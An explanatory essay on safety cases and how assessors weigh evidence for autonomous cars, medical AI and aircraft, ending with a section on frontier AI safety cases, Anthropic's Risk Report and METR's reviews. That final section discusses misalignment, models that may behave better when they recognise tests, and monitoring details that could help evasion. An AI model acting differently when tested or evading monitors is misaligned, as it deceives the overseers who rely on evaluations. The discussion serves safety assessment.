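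The same pattern has appeared with other hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the update, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* records that Waymo also filed a recall over flooded roads after one of its empty cars encountered an impassable stretch in April 2026.

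In a safety case, the claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers is separate from the claim that they do not enter closed lanes. The operating data support the first claim but contradict the second. They are also the best available test of a remedy. After an update intended to prevent such incidents, eleven occurred in 40 days, which is stronger evidence about the update than the earlier simulations and track tests.

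### Combining prior confidence with failure-free miles

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence from before the car's first mile. In practice, an assessor has usually seen simulations, hazard analyses or proofs about a backup system. Bayesian statistics can include such evidence, but the usual methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify those probabilities in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes one or two statements they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything those statements leave open.

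In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 90% confident that a car would cause at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The claim under test is only that the car is no worse than human drivers. The remaining 10% allows for a car that is worse, and the method assumes that such a car would be only just worse. This is the worst case because a slightly worse car can go a long way without a death, which makes it the hardest to tell from a good one.

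Now suppose the car drives 69 million miles without a death. The very safe car had a 99% chance of doing this, and the slightly bad one had a 47% chance. Weighting these by the assessor's initial beliefs gives 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89 for the safe car and 0.10 × 0.47 = 0.047 for the bad one. The assessor's new confidence in the claim is:

0.89 ÷ (0.89 + 0.047) = 95%

So 69 million miles replace 275 million. The saving depends entirely on the initial confidence.

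| Initial confidence that the car is 100 times better than a human driver | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no worse |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor with 50% confidence needs almost exactly the test distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one with less confidence needs more. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise recommends the method for making testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high.

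The 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Learned driving systems have a short history of this kind compared with the long one for railway signals. If one death occurs, the same formula requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million, because a death would be extremely unlikely in a car as safe as the assessor had believed. Without further evidence, no number of miles can support a claim stronger than the assessor's original target.

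Aircraft makers build confidence in stages. Rushby points out that about 1,000 test flights, along with the other evidence, may be enough to support a prediction for the first six months of service by a small fleet, though they could never support one for the whole life of an aircraft type. Those six months then support a prediction for the next six, with more aircraft. This works only if the operators notice failures and can ground the fleet, and if the aircraft stays essentially the same.

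### Proven-in-use arguments

A developer who reuses a component may cite its record in earlier products as evidence that it is safe in the new one. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 allow such "proven-in-use" arguments. For the highest integrity level, ISO 26262 requires about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. A part used in three million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would reach that total in about a year, but most aircraft parts could not realistically reach it.

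Past operating hours are evidence of a component's safety only if the component is the same, it does the same job in similar conditions, and someone would have noticed and reported its failures. The standard example of what can go wrong is the European rocket Ariane 5, which reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software was unchanged, but the new rocket built up horizontal speed faster. This made a number too large for the space the software allotted to it, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute into its first flight in 1996.

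Moving a driverless car to a new city raises the same problem. Zhao and colleagues continue their example with a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car will be no worse than human drivers in a second city.

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous for the car | Further miles without a death in the second city |
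|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is more than the 69 million miles needed for the first city. The assessor was 90% confident that the car was extremely safe in the first city, but has only the weaker belief that it will do no worse in the second than in the first.

The same arithmetic applies to a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. A 1% doubt about whether the update made the car worse requires 19 million miles of driving. A company that releases a new version every month would have to drive that far each month. Tests that compare the two versions on the same scenarios can reduce the doubt, but only for those scenarios.

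Assessors can give miles driven in earlier conditions partial weight as evidence of safety in new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate this weight for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their invented example, 14% of winter situations and 9% of summer ones are adverse, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter situations without a failure then count as much as about 120 such summer situations. Additional winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

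Applying summer data to winter driving would be much harder to justify. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so no number of miles driven in Phoenix will show how its cars behave on a snow-covered street in Chicago.

### Leading indicators

Crashes are lagging indicators, which reveal a problem only after it has caused harm, so developers also track leading indicators such as near misses, late braking and pedestrians that one sensor detects and another misses. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers define safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold for it. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is no longer supported and the developer has to respond, even if no one was hurt.

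A safety case might claim, for example, that a car enters a closed freeway lane at most once in ten million freeway miles. Each incursion would count as evidence against the claim, so the developer would not have to wait for a collision to test it. This indicator works only if the company notices every incursion. If it relies on complaints or social media videos, a low count may just mean that few people saw the incursions.

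The evidence that leading indicators predict harm is mixed. In one American study, researchers fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Feng Guo and colleagues reported in 2010 that the frequencies of crashes and near-crashes were strongly related, and found no sign that the two had different causes. But estimates based on near-crashes tended to understate how much behaviours such as looking away from the road raised the risk of a crash.

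Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents on record had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. One possible reason is that careful airlines report more incidents. Another is that minor incidents often have different causes from fatal crashes, so reducing incidents need not reduce crashes.

Driverless fleets have had too few serious crashes for a similar check. Waymo's whole record includes about three serious-injury crashes, so nobody could tell which of a dozen indicators had predicted them. For now, an indicator that measures a necessary step before a particular accident, such as entering a closed lane before hitting a worker, is more convincing than a general count of hard braking.

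### Incident reports in aviation and medicine

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many of them about mistakes that nobody else would have known about. The reports are good evidence that a hazard exists, but because reporting is voluntary, NASA warns users not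 to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

Reports about medical devices in the United States depend on someone recognising that a device has caused harm. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is voluntary for individual clinicians. The public database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it.

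The database contains few reports about AI devices. A 2025 study by Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 reports about the 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023, and almost all of them concerned a few products. Most of the other devices may be safe, or hospitals may seldom use them, or their errors may go unreported. Nobody can tell from the database which explanation is right, so a manufacturer that cites an absence of reports offers very little evidence of safety.

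Late reporting is another weakness. In 2025, Alexander Everhart and colleagues published an analysis of about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022, covering devices of all kinds. They found that 71% arrived within the 30-day limit and about 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Such delays could cause a regulator to miss a sudden rise in problems after a software update.

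The categories also describe broken equipment better than wrong answers. In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues studied 266 reports about machine-learning devices and traced 82% of them to problems with the input data, such as poor images. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to have harmed a patient. A radiologist who trusts a mistaken "all clear" may never learn of the error, and so cannot report it.

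Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which covers AI of every kind, draw largely on news stories. They help developers find hazards they have not considered, but they over-represent dramatic failures compared with common ones.

Errors are easier to notice in aviation than in medicine. A pilot who descends too early usually finds out within minutes. When the first version of Epic's sepsis model failed to raise an alert, the patient looked like any other who had developed sepsis. A better reporting form would not reveal such failures, so a hospital that wants to know how often its own software is wrong has to compare the software's output with patients' records, as the Michigan researchers did.

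## How assessors weigh and combine evidence

When a hospital compares its software's output with patients' records, the result may contradict the supplier's test report. Someone then has to decide how much weight to give each. Assessors of cars and aircraft face the same problem, usually with many more artefacts.

### Five parts of weight

An assessor can check five things that contribute to an artefact's weight:

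- relevance, or how closely the system, conditions and outcome in the artefact match those in the claim
- trustworthiness, or whether the people and methods behind it would have revealed an unwelcome result
- coverage, or how many of the relevant situations it includes
- independence, or whether a mistake in the other evidence would also have affected it
- currency, or whether it still describes the version and conditions in use.

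Suppose a manufacturer adapts SMIRK's detector for real cars and claims that it misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres on rural roads in daylight. A test report gives a miss rate of 3.2% on simulated images. But in a log of supervised road drives, the detector missed 40 (10%) of the 400 pedestrians that a laser scanner recorded within 50 metres.

| Part of weight | Test report on simulated images | Log of road drives |
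|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Daylight, but simulated pedestrians | Real pedestrians, but 130 of them at dusk |
| Trustworthiness | The simulator knows where every pedestrian is | The scanner may have overlooked some people too |
| Coverage | Thousands of images, but only eight human figures | 400 different people, but only a few routes |
| Independence | Uses the same simulator as the training images | Does not depend on the simulator |
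| Currency | Current version | Version before the last retraining |

To resolve the conflict, an assessor can start by removing the 130 pedestrians at dusk, because the claim concerns daylight. If the detector missed 27 of them, it missed 13 of the 270 in daylight, or 4.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6% to 8%. The log then no longer contradicts the test report, but it does not show that the detector meets the limit either. Averaging the two miss rates would be a poor alternative, because the result of 6.6% is within the limit but describes neither the simulator nor the road.

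The manufacturer could now run the current version on the images from the drives, which is much cheaper than driving again. It would also need more data. If the miss rate stayed at 4.8%, about 600 independent pedestrians would bring the upper end of the interval below 7%. The manufacturer would also need someone to check a sample of the images by eye, because more drives with the same scanner would not reveal the people it overlooks.

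### Checklists and expert judgement

Assessors often rely on checklists and their own judgement. A checklist helps them spot missing documents, but is less useful for deciding whether the documents together show that a system is safe.

Other standards besides DO-178C leave their safety argument implicit. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that this becomes a problem when a standard's assumptions no longer hold. Many standards assume that safety functions are simple, like an emergency stop. A mobile robot that swerves around people has to predict where they will go, and a complete set of documents designed for emergency stops may show little about whether the robot predicts correctly.

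Few experiments have asked reviewers to find planted flaws in a whole safety case, so nobody knows how often two assessors would reach the same verdict. The nearest comparison is an experiment published in 1995, in which Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili asked 48 graduate students to look for known faults in software requirements documents. Students with a general checklist found no more faults than students with no method, but those who each concentrated on a particular class of fault found about a third more. Team meetings made no net difference, because the teams dropped about as many real faults in them as they found.

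Professional assessors may do better than students, and a safety argument is a different kind of document. The result still supports giving each reviewer a specific job, such as comparing the test conditions with the operational design domain, instead of the same list.

### Grades and labels

Assessors can also grade each body of evidence. GRADE, the most widely used scheme in medicine, rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Assessors lower the grade for bias, inconsistent results, indirect relevance, imprecision or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. MASAI's finding on interval cancers would start at high, but an assessor might lower the grade for imprecision if the finding were used to claim that AI reduces these cancers.

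Grades show the reasons for a judgement, but not how to combine several judgements. An assessor who takes the lowest grade is being cautious but disregards the support that separate sources can give each other, while taking the average can hide a serious gap.

Integrity levels are also labels, but they grade the rigour a system needs rather than the evidence it has. Adler and Klaes give two reasons why the usual tables of safety measures for each level are hard to extend to AI. First, standards don't state how effective the measures for conventional software must be, so nobody can show that a new measure for AI is equally effective. Second, most learned components fail far too often to meet the numerical targets. A function at the highest level of IEC 61508 may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, whereas Adler and Klaes put typical error rates for image classifiers and similar models at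 between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

They propose that developers instead argue in each case that their chosen measures are enough. The argument can be modular. For example, a supplier might guarantee that its infrared camera detects every worker, provided nobody's clothing hides their body heat. The robot's manufacturer must then show that this condition holds, perhaps by restricting what workers wear.

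### Two sources with a shared flaw

Assessors can use Bayesian statistics to combine evidence numerically. An artefact supports a claim only when its result is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a detector meets its limit on real roads. A good detector passes a test on simulated images 95% of the time, and a bad one passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the assessor's confidence that the detector is good is:

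0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) = 90.5%

The detector then passes a set of simulated drives, which good and bad detectors pass at the same rates. If the two tests are independent, a good detector passes both about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and a bad one 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). Confidence rises to:

0.9025 ÷ (0.9025 + 0.01) = 98.9%

But both tests use the same simulator. Suppose there is an 8% chance that it draws pedestrians too clearly, in which case a bad detector passes everything. A bad detector still passes each test 10% of the time overall, but most of those passes now come from the flaw. When the flaw is present, it affects both tests, so a bad detector passes both about 8% of the time:

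0.9025 ÷ (0.9025 + 0.0804) = 91.8%

| Evidence | Confidence that the detector is good |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 50% |
| Simulated images | 90.5% |
| Simulated images and drives, treated as independent | 98.9% |
| Simulated images and drives, allowing for the shared flaw | 91.8% |
| Simulated images and a weaker road test | 96.8% |

The shared flaw removes about five sixths of the gain from the simulated drives. In the last row, a small road test that a bad detector passes 30% of the time replaces the simulated drives. This test is much less demanding but adds more confidence, because a flaw in the simulator cannot affect it.

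A Bayesian network represents this reasoning as a diagram, with a box for the claim, one for the flaw and one for each test result, and arrows showing which boxes influence which. When the assessor enters a result, software updates the probabilities in the other boxes. The diagram is useful even if the numbers are rough, because drawing it requires the assessor to decide whether two results depend on the same simulator, team or assumption.

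In 2003, Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood examined "multi-legged" arguments, which support a claim with more than one line of evidence, such as testing and proof. They compared two legs to two separately written programs. Like the programs, the legs can fail together, so an assessor cannot simply multiply the doubts about each leg.

In 2007, Littlewood and David Wright analysed an idealised example of a safety argument with two lines of evidence, or "legs". In one plausible version, adding a verification leg to a testing leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. In other versions, adding a second leg reduced confidence in the claim even though that leg entirely supported it.

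Suppose, for example, that the detector's two simulated tests are so strict that a good detector passes each only 70% of the time if the simulator is sound, but always passes if the simulator is flawed. Confidence in the detector is 87.9% after one pass but falls to 86.8% after two, because two passes on such strict tests are a reason to suspect the simulator, and this outweighs the evidence they give that the detector is good.

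### The dispute over numerical confidence

In a study that NASA published in 2016, Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, five used other mathematical theories of evidence such as Dempster–Shafer theory, and two used different approaches. The methods' creators had mostly supported them with examples whose answers looked plausible. Graydon and Holloway changed details of these examples and got implausible answers from all 12 methods.

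One recurring problem was that strong evidence on most points could hide missing or contrary evidence on another. A simple average has the same problem. If an assessor is 99% confident that a developer has controlled each of nine hazards but has no evidence about the tenth, the average is 89%, which might look acceptable even though the tenth hazard could kill someone every week. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed much more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

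Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept this criticism. They want assessors to establish that an argument is logically sound before calculating anything, so that no score can compensate for a missing step. Assessors can then use probabilities to find where more evidence would help most. Other researchers have kept numerical methods but tried to make the rules for combining evidence explicit. Rui Wang, Jérémie Guiochet and colleagues, for example, distinguish premises that are all necessary from premises that each provide separate support. Every premise in the ten hazards example is necessary, so an average would be the wrong rule.

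There is also a case for using numbers at all. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argued in 2007 that doubt about a claim contributes to the risk. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, the system always fails if the claim is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 1.1%

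The worst-case rate is 11 times the claimed rate, and almost all of it comes from the assessor's 1% doubt. An assessor who recorded only "high confidence" could easily overlook that. Conservative Bayesian inference applies similar worst-case reasoning to test driving.

The counterexamples show that numerical methods can give badly wrong results, but they do not show how often this would happen when assessors use the methods carefully. No one has shown that unaided judgement does better. For now, the calculations are more useful for finding hidden assumptions than for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

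### Searching for defeaters

An assessor can also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument. Researchers often classify them by what they attack. For the claim that a detector stays within its 7% limit, a rebutting defeater would attack the claim itself, for example with a road test that found a 10% miss rate. An undermining defeater would attack the evidence, for example by showing that annotators had overlooked pedestrians. An undercutting defeater would attack the step from the evidence to the claim, for example by showing that simulated pedestrians are easier to recognise than real ones.

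Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, makes this search central. Authors write each step of the argument so that its conclusion follows from its premises, and add a "side-claim" that explains why the step is valid. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the claims, evidence or side-claims. The authors must answer each defeater, change the system, or record the defeater as a residual doubt and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can stop when nobody can identify credible new information that would change the decision.

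Assurance 2.0 also separates what an artefact measures from the conclusions drawn from it. SMIRK's test report records misses on simulated images, and a separate step has to connect these to misses on the road. Assessors also consider how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false, as in the Bayesian example.

The stopping rule depends on what reviewers can imagine. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues tried to make the search more systematic by collecting defeaters from literature published between 2004 and 2024. They found six usable safety arguments in ten papers and sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories. Many of their examples concern small drones. The table gives examples from three categories, with a similar defeater for a pedestrian detector.

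| Category | Drone example | Similar defeater for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone flew successfully, so every part works | The car avoided the pedestrian, so the detector works |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery | Low sun dazzles the camera |
| Validity of evidence | The training data omitted wind patterns around tall buildings | The training data omitted wheelchair users |

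The taxonomy can alert reviewers to problems they might have missed, but it comes from a small sample that includes the team's own drone work. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap and that published cases may reinforce familiar patterns. Some examples also need care. They classify the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well as a gambler's fallacy. By the 3/n rule, 100 independent flights without a failure do support the claim that the failure rate is below 3%, though they are poor evidence for a much stronger claim.

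### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot pipe. The danger came from design changes made decades earlier. The best opportunity to discover it was the safety case that BAE Systems prepared for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

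Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. BAE Systems presented the work as complete although it had left about 40% of hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work when it should not have. The Ministry of Defence's project team then accepted it.

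The argument was circular because the safety case was supposed to establish whether the aircraft was safe, but the team preparing it used the belief that it was safe to decide how thoroughly to look for hazards. A team working this way would probably produce a favourable document whether or not the aircraft had a serious flaw. In Bayesian terms, a document that is about equally likely in either case should hardly change an assessor's confidence, whatever its length.

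The aircraft's record was evidence, but its relevance was limited because the fleet had not been refuelling in the air for the whole period it covered, and aircraft deteriorate with age. An independent reviewer who asked what harm each open hazard could cause would have been more likely to notice the problem than one who checked that the report had every section.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and have them written mainly by the people who operate the system. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would not start from the conclusion that the system is safe.

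### Do safety cases work?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence, a problem that better execution alone would not fix. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports a related criticism, that safety cases can give false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write or review.

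Buhl and colleagues nevertheless favour safety cases, because an explicit argument gives outsiders something to challenge and developers can use whichever methods suit a new technology. The search for defeaters also partly answers Leveson's objection, since reviewers then do what she recommends. This works only if they have enough time and knowledge, and the authority to delay the project.

There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases are effective. Serious accidents are rare, and industries usually adopted safety cases together with new regulators, inspections and equipment, so a fall in accidents would be hard to attribute to safety cases alone. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. This is weak evidence because many practitioners write or review safety cases for a living, and a system with a bad safety case may still run for years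 without an accident.

Prescriptive standards have the same gap in their evidence, so that gap is not a reason to prefer them. Researchers could at least test whether safety cases help reviewers find flaws. They could plant flaws in the documents for a realistic system, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same artefacts without an argument, and count how many flaws each group found. This would test the main benefit that supporters claim, though it would not measure the effect on accidents.

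### What happens when the system changes

Even a sound safety case can go out of date. A new camera may invalidate the test report, the calculation of stopping distances and an assumption about rain, but not the record of staff competence. Change impact analysis identifies which artefacts a change affects.

*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) covered 97 practitioners from 28 countries and 16 application domains. The respondents had most often analysed how a change affects safety evidence when a new system changed during development. About 40% had never done this analysis to certify an existing system for a different operating context, the situation in which Ariane 4's software failed on Ariane 5.

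Respondents did much of the work manually. For each artefact, the table gives the share who analysed the effects of a change without any tools, not even a search function.

| Artefact that changed | Fully manual analysis |
|---|---|
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% |
| Safety case | 56% |
| Safety analysis results | 41% |
| Requirements | 40% |
| Source code | 32% |

In a ten-year-old survey of practitioners, tools for tracing links were least common for assumptions and operating conditions, although a safety case applies only under the conditions it states. Half of the respondents said that inadequate tools were a problem in most or all projects, and a third said the same about determining how a change affected safety. More experienced practitioners met these problems almost as often as others. The percentages are probably lower today because language models can help to trace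 links, but a tool can trace a link only if someone has recorded it.

Safety cases also seemed to change less than they should. About 29% of respondents said that changes to other evidence had never affected the safety case, or had in few projects. De la Vara and colleagues suggest that teams may write the safety case after most changes are over, that the changes may not matter to the argument, or that companies may be failing to update it. The survey does not show which explanation is right, but the last is a serious possibility because a safety case refers to most of the artefacts that change.

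Writing the safety case late would avoid some updates but risk the Nimrod problem, because by then the design is finished and everyone wants approval. Recording which changes would invalidate each claim is a better approach. The FDA's change control plans partly do this by setting the test for a new version in advance.

### Frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, face a more extreme version of the same difficulty because their models change every few months and users can apply them to almost any task.

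Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case for such a system could look like. The objective might be to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. No test could measure that directly, so the developer in the example argues that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried (an "inability argument"). Evidence includes tests of dangerous abilities, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much the system could improve with better tools and prompts. The sketch allows for a year of such improvements, and the developer needs a new safety case once the system has improved by more than that.

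Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an attempt at a structured argument of this kind. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its analysis of the threats is sufficient.

One of the eight is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, which Anthropic has not detected, is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. It judges that each kind alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

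This is a multi-legged argument, and its lines of evidence may share a flaw. If models behave better when they recognise a test, both the reassuring experience with earlier models and the tests of new ones could be misleading. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In October they agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher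 risk. A reassuring result carries little weight if the methods would have produced the same result when the risk was higher.

Their verdict therefore rests mostly on an inability argument, that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument weakens as models improve, and has to be made again for each more capable model. A finding that safeguards worked might have carried over to the next model with some further tests.

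Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that appeared only in that version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's checks.

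In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI that automates AI research was very low. In November, with much greater access to internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

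METR's greater access to evidence did not let outsiders check its reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion from it.

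Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, argued in September that formal checks of safety cases may be premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, she says AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on the tests. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more concrete evidence, so that competitors can try to reproduce it and independent scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Publication would reveal some information that developers now keep secret, and details of monitoring could help someone evade it. But without the underlying evidence, readers of METR's November assessment have to rely largely on METR's judgement.
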